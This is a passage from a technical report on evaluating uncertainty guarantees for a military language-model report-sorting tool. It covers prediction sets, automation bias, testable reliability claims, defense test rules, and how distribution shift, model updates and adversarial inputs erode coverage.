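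*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favorable results from a study with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. Participants labeled images with no help, the model's best guess, its ten best guesses, or a prediction set. The best guesses were shown with the model's probabilities. People with prediction sets were less accurate than people with best guesses on ordinary images, but more accurate on images distorted by effects such as blur or snow. For the hardest distorted images, the ten best guesses included the correct label only 20% of the time. The prediction sets included it 90% of the time, but they averaged 91 labels. A list that long would be tedious to read, but the sorter's lists can never exceed six labels.

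Sets can also make people less accurate where the model is weak. In the photograph task of Cresswell and colleagues, people with sets tended to be less accurate than people without help on objects the model did badly on, such as bandages and batteries. The sorter's team should therefore check analysts' accuracy separately on reports about cyber incidents, where half of the tool's filings are wrong.

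### Unequal benefit across groups

A headquarters may care whether prediction sets help analysts equally with urgent and routine reports, or with reports in different languages. Giving a group with low coverage its own threshold corrects the coverage, but can make the benefit less equal across groups.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used 600 people and three tasks to measure how much prediction sets raised the odds of a correct answer in each group. It then divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

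| Task | One threshold for all | Separate thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations in photographs, grouped by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations in biographies, grouped by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotions in voice recordings, grouped by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Using a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal but benefits less equal in every task. Separate thresholds give difficult groups longer sets, which help people less. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Participants shown these sets were slightly less accurate on photographs of older people than participants without help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

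Cresswell and colleagues recommend making set sizes equal across groups instead, but their data only partly support this. A different method gave the two genders almost identical average set sizes in the biographies, yet the ratio was 1.34, about the same as with separate thresholds. For urgent reports, equal set sizes could also leave coverage low. In the earlier example, the correct category was missing from almost half of their lists. Sending all 200 urgent reports to analysts without a list would avoid both problems, but analysts would complete fewer other reviews that day.

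### Whether coverage is the right guarantee for a decision

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether coverage is what a decision maker needs. A calibrated probability for each possible answer lets a person weigh how serious different mistakes would be and choose the action with the lowest expected loss, provided the person knows nothing that the model doesn't. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it.

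Suppose filing a maintenance report under supply carries a loss of 50 because it delays a repair, while filing a supply report under maintenance carries a loss of only 10. Both reports in the table have the same list, supply and maintenance. These losses ignore the other four categories.

| Report | Supply | Maintenance | Expected cost of choosing supply | Expected cost of choosing maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
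| A | 48% | 37% | 18.5 | 4.8 |
| B | 84% | 14% | 7.0 | 8.4 |

An analyst who sees the probabilities would choose maintenance for A and supply for B, but one who sees only the list can't tell the two reports apart.

Their second objection is that organizations often keep an expert in charge because the expert may have knowledge the model lacks, and neither the model's probabilities nor its coverage guarantee reflects that knowledge. Coverage is also an average over many cases, while the analyst has to decide about one.

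Kiyani and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues discuss, offer one answer to the first objection. They prove that a prediction set is enough for a cautious decision maker who has only the set and wants to limit the worst loss. That person finds the worst loss each action could bring if the true answer is in the set, then picks the action for which that loss is smallest. For both reports above, that action is sending the report to maintenance, with a worst loss of 10 instead of 50. This policy is sensible for a warning that might concern an attack, but in routine sorting it would send many supply reports to the wrong desk.

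The trials with people give another partial answer, because sets can improve accuracy even without a theory of how best to use them. Hullman and colleagues reply that the measured effects are small, about 4 percentage points on distorted images in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Cresswell and Sui's team also withheld the model's probabilities from all participants, so their trial can't show whether sets are better than calibrated probabilities.

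Probabilities also have practical problems. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study that found people performed better when the model's confidence was skewed, and another that found confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. Hullman and colleagues accept that people may not use probabilities ideally, and that a short list can focus their attention or show them a possibility they had overlooked.

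One suggestion is to start from what the user needs, for instance by limiting the length of the lists of categories and then making coverage as high as possible. Cresswell (2025), in *Conformal Prediction*, describes a method that fits this advice. It shortens a document by removing sentences, and guarantees with a chosen probability that all the important ones are kept. Each user can label the important sentences. For analysts with 800 reports to read, shortened reports may be more useful than a list of categories.

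Hullman and colleagues' argument is persuasive for tools like the sorter, which already has a rescaled probability for each of its six categories. If the team shows analysts a list, it should show the probabilities beside it. The argument is weaker for a tool that can't produce calibrated probabilities.

### Intelligence analysts and automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The evidence about national-security users is less direct than the trials above. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes January 2026 Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on them even when they knew they were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender." The article applies the finding to the military but doesn't describe an experiment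 with military users. It also quotes a former senior military official who said that, because of the pace of deployment, there may be no monitoring of how the tools affect users.

*Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025) presents and evaluates eight visual ways to mark uncertainty in language-model summaries for intelligence analysts, along with four prototypes of a system that helps analysts check those summaries. These are useful starting points for the airfield summaries, where readers need to see which claims are doubtful. The project's stated contributions do not include a measured improvement in analysts' accuracy or speed.

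In the public trials, cases that confused the model tended to confuse people too, and wrong suggestions misled people who were unsure. Both patterns probably apply to analysts, but the sizes of the effects may be quite different. Participants in the trials decided about a photograph or a short text and had little at stake. Analysts have training and can call the sender of a report, which should help them reject a bad suggestion, but they also work long shifts under time pressure, which could make them accept it.

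A headquarters can test this on its own staff by showing the tool's suggestion on a random half of the deferred reports. With 500 reports in each half and a second reviewer to settle the correct categories, the trial would reliably detect an increase in analyst error from 15% to 22%. It would probably miss a change of two or three points.

### Less checking of filed reports

Deferral may also change how people treat the reports that the tool files itself. If analysts know that doubtful reports go to a queue, they may assume that the rest are correct. The wildlife experiment used only deferred images, so it can't show whether this happens, but the Wharton research suggests that it could.

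Suppose the people who receive the 1,200 filed reports notice half of the 24 misfiled ones and send them back, leaving 12. If they come to trust the tool and notice only one in ten, about 22 remain. Those ten extra mistakes matter little beside the 120 that the analysts make. But if the tool's error rate on filed reports rose from 2% to 10%, it would misfile 120 reports a day. If readers noticed half of those, 60 would remain, and if they noticed only one in ten, 108 would.

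The loss of checking is therefore most serious when the tool gets worse, and it also makes the decline harder to notice because fewer reports come back. Telling analysts that about one filed report in 50 is wrong may help, but people who almost never find an error will probably stop looking. Random audits of filed reports are more reliable, and the staffing plan should include time for them. Auditing 100 reports a day at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. The nine analysts work a combined 72 hours a day and spend 67 of them on reviews, so they have time for the audits.

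## Checking a claimed guarantee before the tool is fielded

The sorter's team knows how it chose its thresholds and how many labels it used. But a headquarters that buys a finished tool may get only a supplier's statement that the tool is "95% reliable", which no test could confirm or refute. There is some direct defense evidence on checking such claims. A contractor has described trials of a checking tool on Army doctrine, and the US and UK defense ministries have published rules for testing AI.

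### The parts of a testable claim

For the sorter, a testable version of "95% reliable" would be:

> Of the reports that the sorter files at a threshold of 0.90, at most 3.9% are in the wrong category. This limit applies to English-language reports that reach this headquarters over its unclassified network. It holds for model version 2.1 with a temperature of 1.5, calibrated on reports received from April 1 to June 29, 2026. The method used to calculate the limit sets it too low at most 5% of the time.

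| Part of the claim | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity (selective risk) | The supplier may mean set coverage, or errors per report received |
| Level (3.9%) | No result could contradict the claim |
| Population of queries | The figure may come from benchmark questions |
| Model version | An update may change the scores while the claim stays in the brochure |
| Calibration date | The buyer can't tell how old the evidence is |
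| Chance that the bound fails (5%) | The supplier may quote the observed 2% as if it were a limit |

The 5% is the accepted chance that the sample of labeled reports was misleading. The supplier should also hand over the counts, here 6 errors in 300 filed reports, so the buyer can repeat the calculation.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organizing all the evidence about a US defense system, from the origin of its training data to its cybersecurity tests, around explicit "assurance claims". A statistical limit like the sorter's would be one such claim. Dstl's researchers similarly suggested using conformal methods to help decide whether a model is ready for release.

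### HemingwAI's 81.8% confidence score

*HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026), a paper in the proceedings of a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes a tool that checks language-model answers against trusted documents. ASRC Federal, a defense contractor, built the tool.

HemingwAI splits an answer into short factual claims and searches a document collection for passages about each one. It classifies the passages as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. A small language model also rates the whole answer for completeness, relevance and subjectivity. The user sees the answer with supported claims in green and links to the source pages. The tool's "confidence score" is the share of claims that the documents support, which was 81.8% (18 of 22) in one example.

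A score of 81.8% (18 of 22 claims supported) doesn't mean the answer has an 81.8% chance of being correct. Suppose earlier checks had shown that 97% of the claims the tool marks as supported are true, and that half of the others are. On average, about 88% of the 22 claims would be true, but if errors were independent, the chance that all 22 are true would be only about 4%. A reader can't work out either figure from the score alone, because both depend on how often the tool's verdicts are right.

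Contradicted and unmentioned claims also affect the score equally, although a contradiction is a much stronger sign of error. A supported claim can also be false if its source is wrong. In another example, the tool's comparison of two editions of an Army operations manual scored 100% because the tool could verify every claim. The company's experts confirmed that its checks were correct. But one good answer can't establish that the 100% is a probability, because then every answer with that score would have to be right.

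The team could use labeled answers to convert the score into a probability. They would first decide whether the probability refers to a single claim or to the whole answer. Experts would then label a random sample of answers to real queries without seeing the tool's verdicts. The team would fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression on some of these answers and check the resulting probabilities on the rest.

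At two minutes per claim, labeling 100 answers of 22 claims each would take 73 hours. Claims in the same answer may be right or wrong together, in which case these 2,200 labels would give less information than 2,200 labels from separate answers. Adams and Banerjee plan to collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual claims. Those ratings would be easier to collect, but users would give them after seeing the tool's verdict, and perhaps only for the claims they chose to check.

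### What the HemingwAI trials measured

The benchmark trial used HaluBench, a general collection of about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs. Each pair has a reference passage and a label marking whether the answer contains a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content. The developers first used Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, as a baseline for detecting the hallucinations. They then loaded the reference passages into HemingwAI and converted its verdicts into the same pass or fail labels. HemingwAI was consistently more accurate than the baseline, by 11% to 21%.

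The developers used random runs of 100 pairs, which they say mimics real-world use. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the accuracy measured in such a small run could be off by several percentage points, compared with less than one point on all 15,000 pairs. Some improvement is probably real, because it appeared in repeated runs. The benchmark is also easier than military documents in one respect, since it has a reference passage for every question. In Army doctrine, the paper explains, information on one topic may be spread over several chapters and publications.

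In the second trial, ASRC Federal's own experts questioned the tool about public Army manuals. The paper reports "strong alignment" between the tool's output and the experts' evaluation, and concludes that the tool can reduce analysts' review work. It doesn't report how many queries the experts tried, how often they agreed with the tool or how much time they saved. The experts had also worked with the developers from early on, which probably improved the tool but makes them less independent as judges.

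Neither trial tested whether answers with higher scores are correct more often, which is the minimum requirement for a confidence score. The paper also does not report error rates by question type. HemingwAI blocks some queries, and its notices may cite insufficient knowledge or a topic outside its domain, so a tester would have to separate policy refusals from abstentions.

The case for the tool doesn't depend on its score being a probability. Adams and Banerjee argue that organizations must now either accept unreliable output or limit language models to low-risk tasks. Their tool, HemingwAI, works with any model and on networks cut off from the internet, and it lets users trace each claim to a page. In a live demonstration, a language model wrote that PIR stands for "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct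 term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". The tool links to pages because the experts complained about having to search long manuals for the supporting text.

These are good reasons to try the tool. The display could read "18 of 22 claims supported", which gives the reader the same information and can't be mistaken for a probability.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

Checking even a well-worded claim takes enough test cases, especially if the claim covers a small group. About 50 of the 500 reports in the sorter's test set are urgent. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct category for 41 of those 50, or 82%, when the supplier promised 90%. If the true coverage were 90%, a result of 41 or fewer would still occur by chance 5.8% of the time, so this result isn't enough to reject the promise at the usual 5% level. If the test set instead had 500 urgent reports and the prediction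 sets were correct for 410, also 82%, that probability would be less than one in a million, and the promise would be rejected.

A supplier might present 41 out of 50 as a pass, but that result is also consistent with a true coverage as low as 71%. The table shows which results would settle whether the tool meets the claimed coverage, allowing a 5% chance of error in each direction.

| Urgent reports tested | Coverage is below 90% | Unsettled | Coverage is at least 90% |
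| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40 or fewer covered | 41 to 48 | 49 or 50 |
| 500 | 438 or fewer covered | 439 to 461 | 462 or more |

If the true coverage were 82%, a test on 50 reports would miss the shortfall 59% of the time. Testing about 110 urgent reports would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true coverage were 85%, the same chance would require about 250. Only one report in ten is urgent, so the team should deliberately select urgent reports for the test.

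Testing many groups makes false failures more likely. If a team tests ten groups at the 5% level and all of them actually meet the target, the probability that at least one fails by chance can be as high as 40%. The test plan should therefore list the groups in advance and account for how many there are.

A tool can meet a 95% coverage guarantee overall and still have no coverage at all for a group with less than 5% of the cases. The computer scientist Aaron Roth made this point at a 2022 workshop for the US Army, summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). He presented a method that aims for the promised coverage in every group on a list fixed beforehand, including overlapping groups. A buyer can ask the supplier which groups are on its list.

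### What official test rules require

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. For the systems it covers, testers must keep an independent test set that the developers never see, with both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of the system's detections that are real) and recall (the share of real cases it detects).

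The manual doesn't require calibrated scores, abstention or separate error rates for groups. It calls for testers to evaluate the "confidence" between users and the system, but here the word means trust, not a number attached to an answer. The sorter seems to fall outside the manual because it runs on a language model, although its job is ordinary classification. Its team could still follow the manual's most useful rule for checking a supplier's claim, the one on independent test data.

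A companion document, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions. Its advice also isn't binding. According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, manuals set out the department's requirements, while guidebooks explain how to meet those requirements.

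The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers language models. It excludes common office tools only where the risk from their output is low. It requires teams to define performance targets for the tool's operating context and demonstrate them to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The tool's requirements must also describe that context, including the distributions of training and test data. These rules cover much of what a testable claim needs, but they set no numerical level of confidence.

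| | DoD Manual 5000.101 | JSP 936, Part 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to language models | No | Yes, except low-risk office tools |
| Calibrated scores | Not required | Not required, but models should provide understandable measures of uncertainty |
| Abstention | Not required | Not required, but teams must demonstrate safe behavior on inputs outside the intended context |
| Error rates by group | Not required, but testers may track bias | Not required, but teams must analyze data and models for harmful bias |

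A supplier could meet the UK recommendation on uncertainty with a badly calibrated percentage, as long as users understood it. Abstention could show safe behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and error rates by group would be a natural part of a bias analysis. JSP 936 leaves both choices to the team.

Part 2 of JSP 936 contains the guidance for applying these rules. It isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with Dstl, so outsiders can't check whether it recommends more. The ministry reviews the document at least every two years, so the next review is due by November 2026.

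The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, so it can't by itself require a supplier to calibrate scores or report errors by group.

Reed, in *Uncertainty Quantification*, proposes a military standard for uncertainty metadata, meaning information attached to an AI output about how uncertain that output is. The standard would make tools easier to compare if it also required evidence that the numbers are calibrated.

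Until then, a buyer who wants these guarantees has to put them in the contract. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that even JSP 936's duty to monitor performance doesn't yet translate into concrete contract terms. A contract for the sorter could state the full claim about its 3.9% limit, name the groups that need their own limits, and give the headquarters the right to test the tool on reports the supplier has never seen, before fielding and after any model update.

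## How operational use breaks the guarantees

The sorter's 3.9% limit on selective risk comes from reports that arrived between April 1 and June 29, 2026, but the headquarters will rely on it for later reports. Rescaling, prediction sets and certified thresholds all assume that the later reports resemble the earlier ones and that the tool scores both the same way. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases used to fit a method and those it is later applied to. The defense evidence on shift consists of an Air Force account of an image-recognition test and a US directive on replacing models. The tests on language models used exam questions and other public data.

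### An Air Force algorithm on a new sensor

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. The program did well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

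The 90% was the program's own confidence on the unfamiliar data. The article gives no accuracy figure for the original sensor, so the case does not show accuracy falling from 90% to 25%. Simpson's remark could mean that the program's average confidence was 90% or that it was confident about nine answers in ten. Either way, a rule that deferred only low-confidence answers would have let most of the errors through.

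The evidence is thin, because it is a spoken remark about an image program and doesn't include the number of test cases. But the cause Simpson gave, the wrong training data, applies to language tools too. Defense One adds that armed forces often have plenty of data from one viewpoint, such as overhead imagery, and very little from any other. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but collecting new pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles is much harder.

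### New types of report

Suppose an allied force starts sending the headquarters reports with a different layout and unfamiliar abbreviations. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* if the inputs change but any given report would still belong in the same category as before. The change breaks the assumption that old and new reports come from the same source. The threshold set contains no allied reports, so its 500 scores can't show how well the sorter handles them.

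If allied reports make up 30% of the total and only 50% of their lists contain the correct category, set coverage falls from 90% to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. The number of incomplete lists rises from 200 to 440 a day, and 300 of those are for allied reports.

Some abstention failures are harder to notice. In the next example, a new type makes up 25% of the reports. The sorter files 70% of them, and 15% of those go into the wrong category.

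| | Reports per day | Filed | Misfiled | Answer rate | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 2,000 | 1,200 | 24 | 60% | 2% |
| After: familiar reports | 1,500 | 900 | 18 | 60% | 2% |
| After: new type | 500 | 350 | about 52 | 70% | 15% |
| After: all reports | 2,000 | 1,250 | about 70 | 62.5% | 5.6% |

The selective risk has nearly tripled and exceeds the certified limit, but a dashboard that tracks volume, answer rate and the length of the analysts' queue wouldn't reveal this. It would show the same 2,000 reports, a slightly higher answer rate and a queue of 750 instead of 800, which a manager might take for a small improvement. Displaying the average confidence of filed reports wouldn't help much, because every filed report scores at least 0.90, even if it is in the wrong category.

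### How far coverage can fall

The *total variation distance* puts a limit on the loss of coverage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of cases, $P$ and $Q$, give to any one event:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \max_A \,\lvert P(A) - Q(A)\rvert$$

The distance is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with no cases in common. Here a case is a report together with its correct category. Once the team has fixed its threshold, "the list contains the correct category" is one of the events $A$. Its probability can therefore differ between old and new reports by at most the total variation distance:

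$$\text{new coverage} \ge \text{old coverage} - d_{\text{TV}}.$$

If 30% of the reports are of an entirely new type and the rest are like the old ones, the distance is 0.3, so coverage is at least 60%. Coverage was 78% in the allied example, and it would have been 63% if every allied list had been incomplete. It would fall to 60% only if the new reports replaced reports whose lists had all been complete.

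This argument treats the old reports as draws from a single source. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that needs no such assumption. The old cases may drift from day to day or depend on each other, as when one fuel spill produces five follow-up reports. Let $Z$ be the sequence of $n$ old cases followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new case and old case $i$ swapped. For ordinary conformal prediction, the bound is

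$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

The loss is small if swapping the new case with a typical old one would be hard to detect. When the cases are independent and the new case's source is at a distance $d$ from each old case's source, every term in the sum is at most $2d - d^2$. This bound allows almost any kind of data, so its guarantee is weaker. At $d = 0.3$, each term is at most 0.51, and the bound guarantees coverage of only about 39%, compared with 60% from the simpler argument.

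Barber and colleagues also give a stronger version that compares only the nonconformity scores. This matters for text because nearly every report has unique wording, so the distance between two months of reports could be close to 1, and a bound based on the full text would guarantee nothing. The scores reduce each report to one number. If allied reports look different but the scores of their correct categories follow the same distribution as before, coverage doesn't change.

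Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that a change in a prompt's wording or subject harms coverage only to the extent that it changes the scores. They add that nobody can estimate the distance in practice without the correct answers to the new cases. The bounds therefore explain why coverage falls, but a headquarters can't use them to work out how far it has fallen.

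The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes from the bound that old cases unlike the new one do less harm if they have less weight in the calculation, so a team can give recent cases more weight. Real drift can be severe enough to need this. Barber and colleagues show that, on records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a substantial period.

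### Tests on unfamiliar questions

Exam subjects can stand in for new types of report, because researchers can set the threshold on one subject and test it on another. Lin and colleagues did this for 16 open models, using 17 subjects, which give 272 ordered pairs of subjects. The target was 90% coverage, and every model fell well below it on some pairs. Several models missed it on more than half. So the failure that Kumar and colleagues found with computer science and business ethics was not due to an unlucky choice of subjects. But many pairs did reach the target, so a new subject doesn't always break the guarantee.

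A threshold set on one subject can far exceed its error limit on another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. They allowed at most 28% of prediction sets to miss the correct answer. The limit could not be much lower because, in the worst subject, the model's samples included no correct answer for about 27% of questions. With a threshold set on psychology questions, the miss rate usually exceeded 28% in the 13 other subjects and reached 83% in mathematics.

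The method worked when both halves of the data came from the same subject. For two models tested on health and economics questions, the average error rate over 100 random splits was never more than 0.4 percentage points above the limit. Wang and colleagues treat these small excesses as signs that exchangeability was broken. Chance seems a more likely explanation, since results from single splits typically varied by about two to five points.

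Unfamiliar questions also make it harder to decide which answers to withhold. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from the same collection as the training data and half from another one, such as a set of news or trivia questions. The table shows how many questions the model could answer while keeping its answers 80% or 90% accurate, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

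| Score used to choose which questions to answer | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Correction trained on familiar questions | 54% | 27% |
| Correction trained on familiar and some unfamiliar questions | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

The model was more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, so it gave some wrong answers to unfamiliar questions higher confidence than correct answers to familiar ones. Training the correction on unfamiliar questions helped a little, even though they came from a different collection than the unfamiliar ones in the test. Kamath and colleagues note that deferring every unfamiliar question would be too cautious, because models often answer a fair share of them correctly.

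The table gives the highest answer rate possible at each accuracy, which a team can find only if it knows the correct answers to the test questions. It therefore measures the damage to ranking. A fielded tool would also have to use a threshold set on older questions, which might not give the intended accuracy. BERT is far weaker than the models on GenAI.mil, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

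Temperature scaling has the same weakness. Xie and colleagues fitted a single temperature on general instructions, and it barely helped on exam questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a correction based on token probabilities that worked well on the kind of data used to fit it. But when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, the corrected scores were even worse than the raw token probabilities.

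The paper's main method, which learns to predict agreement between a model's answers, stayed better calibrated on new data. With a correction fitted on one group of languages and tested on another, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. This is encouraging for headquarters that receive reports in several languages, but the test used mathematics problems, whose correct answers don't depend on the language.

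### Changed category frequencies

The mix of reports can change even if every report is of a familiar kind. Suppose a hostile cyber campaign raises the share of cyber reports from 2% to 20%. This is *label shift* if the reports within each category look the same as before. It breaks the assumption that categories appear in the same proportions as in the calibration set.

If the sorter's set coverage is 60% on cyber reports and 90.6% on all others, average coverage was 90% before the campaign and falls to 84.5% during it, even though the sorter performs exactly as well on each category as before. With a separate threshold for each category, the coverage guarantee within each category would hold under label shift, but the sorter's team has too few cyber reports to set a useful threshold for them.

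Probabilities also lose their calibration when the mix of reports changes. Suppose that before the campaign, 90% of reports about a network outage at a relay station were about maintenance and 10% were about cyber incidents, and the tool correctly gave them a 90% probability of maintenance. During the campaign, cyber reports are ten times as common, and the share of every other category shrinks by about a fifth. The ratio of maintenance to cyber reports about these outages changes from 9 to 1 to about 7.3 to 10, so the true probability of maintenance is only 42%. The tool would still display 90% and file the report under maintenance.

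### Changed meaning of the same evidence

The correct answer for the same evidence can change over time, which breaks an assumption behind the guarantees. Researchers often call this *concept drift*. For example, a night convoy may have meant routine resupply until an enemy began using such convoys to prepare attacks. In the sorter's case, headquarters might decide that drone repairs now belong under air activity instead of maintenance.

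Suppose drone repairs, which the new rule counts as air activity, make up 6% of reports, and the category lists for those reports contained the correct category 90% of the time under the old rule. If none of those lists includes air activity, overall set coverage falls from 90% to 84.6%. If the sorter files 72 of the day's 120 drone repair reports under maintenance, all 72 are now wrong, and the sorter's selective risk rises from 2% to nearly 8%.

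The incoming reports, confidence scores and answer rate all stay the same, so monitoring them can't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires new labels from analysts who know about the new rule. The old calibration set is also out of date, since its drone repairs are still labeled "maintenance".

### A new model behind the same tool

A threshold applies only to the model and prompt that produced its scores, but US policy now favors frequent model changes. In its AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying future models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30 days with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make GPT-4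 available in its top-secret government cloud.

There is a good case for switching models quickly, since newer ones are usually more accurate, and the memo doesn't order every tool to switch within 30 days. But it also doesn't require teams to refit their thresholds after a switch. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. A team that wants to retest its tool before each update may therefore have to defend the delay.

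Models can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. According to Vincent, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk around February 2026 and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. A federal judge later ruled the department's actions illegal. On GenAI.mil, users can now choose among three suppliers' models, and a threshold fitted for Gemini does not carry a guarantee over to ChatGPT or Grok.

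A more accurate model can make the guarantee worse. Suppose a new model sorts 85% of reports correctly instead of 80%, but scores 1,800 of the day's 2,000 reports above the old threshold of 0.90. If 150 of those are wrong, the selective risk is 8.3%, up from 2%, although total errors have fallen from 400 to 300.

Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks with fixed lists of answers. They kept the models and questions the same across twelve combinations of temperature and *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The table shows average coverage across the models at a temperature of 0.5 with the coarsest quantization. The target was 90%.

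| Task | Threshold from the same settings | Threshold from other settings, average | Threshold from other settings, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting short texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth task, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, although the worst combination of settings left six of the eight models below it. Results varied widely between models. On DBpedia-14, the worst mismatch reduced one model's coverage to 22% and another's only to 89%, averaged over several operating temperatures. Some changes of settings raised coverage above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple order of settings that would let a team predict how much coverage it would lose.

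For example, the sorter lists every category with a rescaled probability of at least 14%. A report with 70% for supply, 18% for maintenance and 3% for each other category is listed under both supply and maintenance. If a software update accidentally removes the temperature of 1.5, the probabilities become 86% for supply and 11% for maintenance. Maintenance then drops off the list, even though the model and the report haven't changed.

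The audit's temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 2, a larger change than a careful team would make by accident. But a supplier may change its default settings without telling users. Doula and Mühlhäuser didn't replace any models or rewrite any prompts, so their figures don't measure the effect of the 30-day policy. A new model changes the scores less predictably than a new temperature does, and could do more or less damage.

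The work a model change causes depends on the tool. The sorter's 1,500 labels record the correct category for each report, so the team can run the same reports through the new model and refit its temperature and thresholds. The labels for the airfield summaries apply only to sentences the old model wrote. A new model will write different summaries, so analysts would have to label another 100 after each change, which takes about 27 hours.

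### Users who adapt to the tool

People change their behavior once they know how a tool works. If the units that send reports notice that the sorter immediately files those that mention a part number, while the rest wait for an analyst, they may start adding part numbers to every report. That would break the assumption that the reports don't depend on the tool.

If the added numbers lift 200 of the 800 deferred reports above the threshold, and the sorter still categorizes only 53% of them correctly, it misfiles another 94 reports a day and its selective risk rises from 2% to 8.4%. Users of a question-answering tool can cause the same problem by rewording a deferred question until the tool answers. They may also ask harder questions as they come to trust it.

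### An adversary who chooses the inputs

An adversary can look for cases that the tool gets wrong, but a guarantee about average error assumes that nobody selects cases this way. Defense One points out that the Air Force test also shows how vulnerable such programs are to false data. If an adversary finds a wording that the sorter always misfiles with high confidence, and plants 200 reports a day that use it, the selective risk rises from 2% to 16%.

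Average set coverage would fall only from 90% to about 82%, even if all 200 lists were incomplete. But the adversary also decides what those reports are about, and could use them to hide the activity the headquarters most needs to see.

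## Monitoring and repairing the guarantees after fielding

The sorter's error rate can nearly triple while its volume, answer rate and confidence scores still look normal, so the headquarters needs other ways to notice a change, such as comparing new reports with old ones or checking a sample of answers. If it can work out what has changed, it may be able to correct the thresholds, although each correction suits only some kinds of change. The language-model tests described here used public material such as exam questions, customer messages and news, and none used a defense tool.

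### Comparing new reports with old ones

Input-drift tests compare incoming reports with the calibration set and need no labels. One kind turns each report into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measures how far a new report lies from the nearest calibration reports. Another kind tracks confidence scores. Either can use CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up departures from normal until the total crosses an alarm level, so it can catch small, persistent changes.

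*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested such detectors on small language models that, like the sorter, choose from a list of options. Each simulated stream had 200 familiar items followed by 200 from a changed source. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm for Qwen3-4B, with false alarms measured on unchanged streams.

| Detector | New subject | Queries that fit no listed option | Changed category frequencies | Altered option list | False alarms |
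| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM on the highest probability | 97% | 94% | 0% | 8% | 5% |
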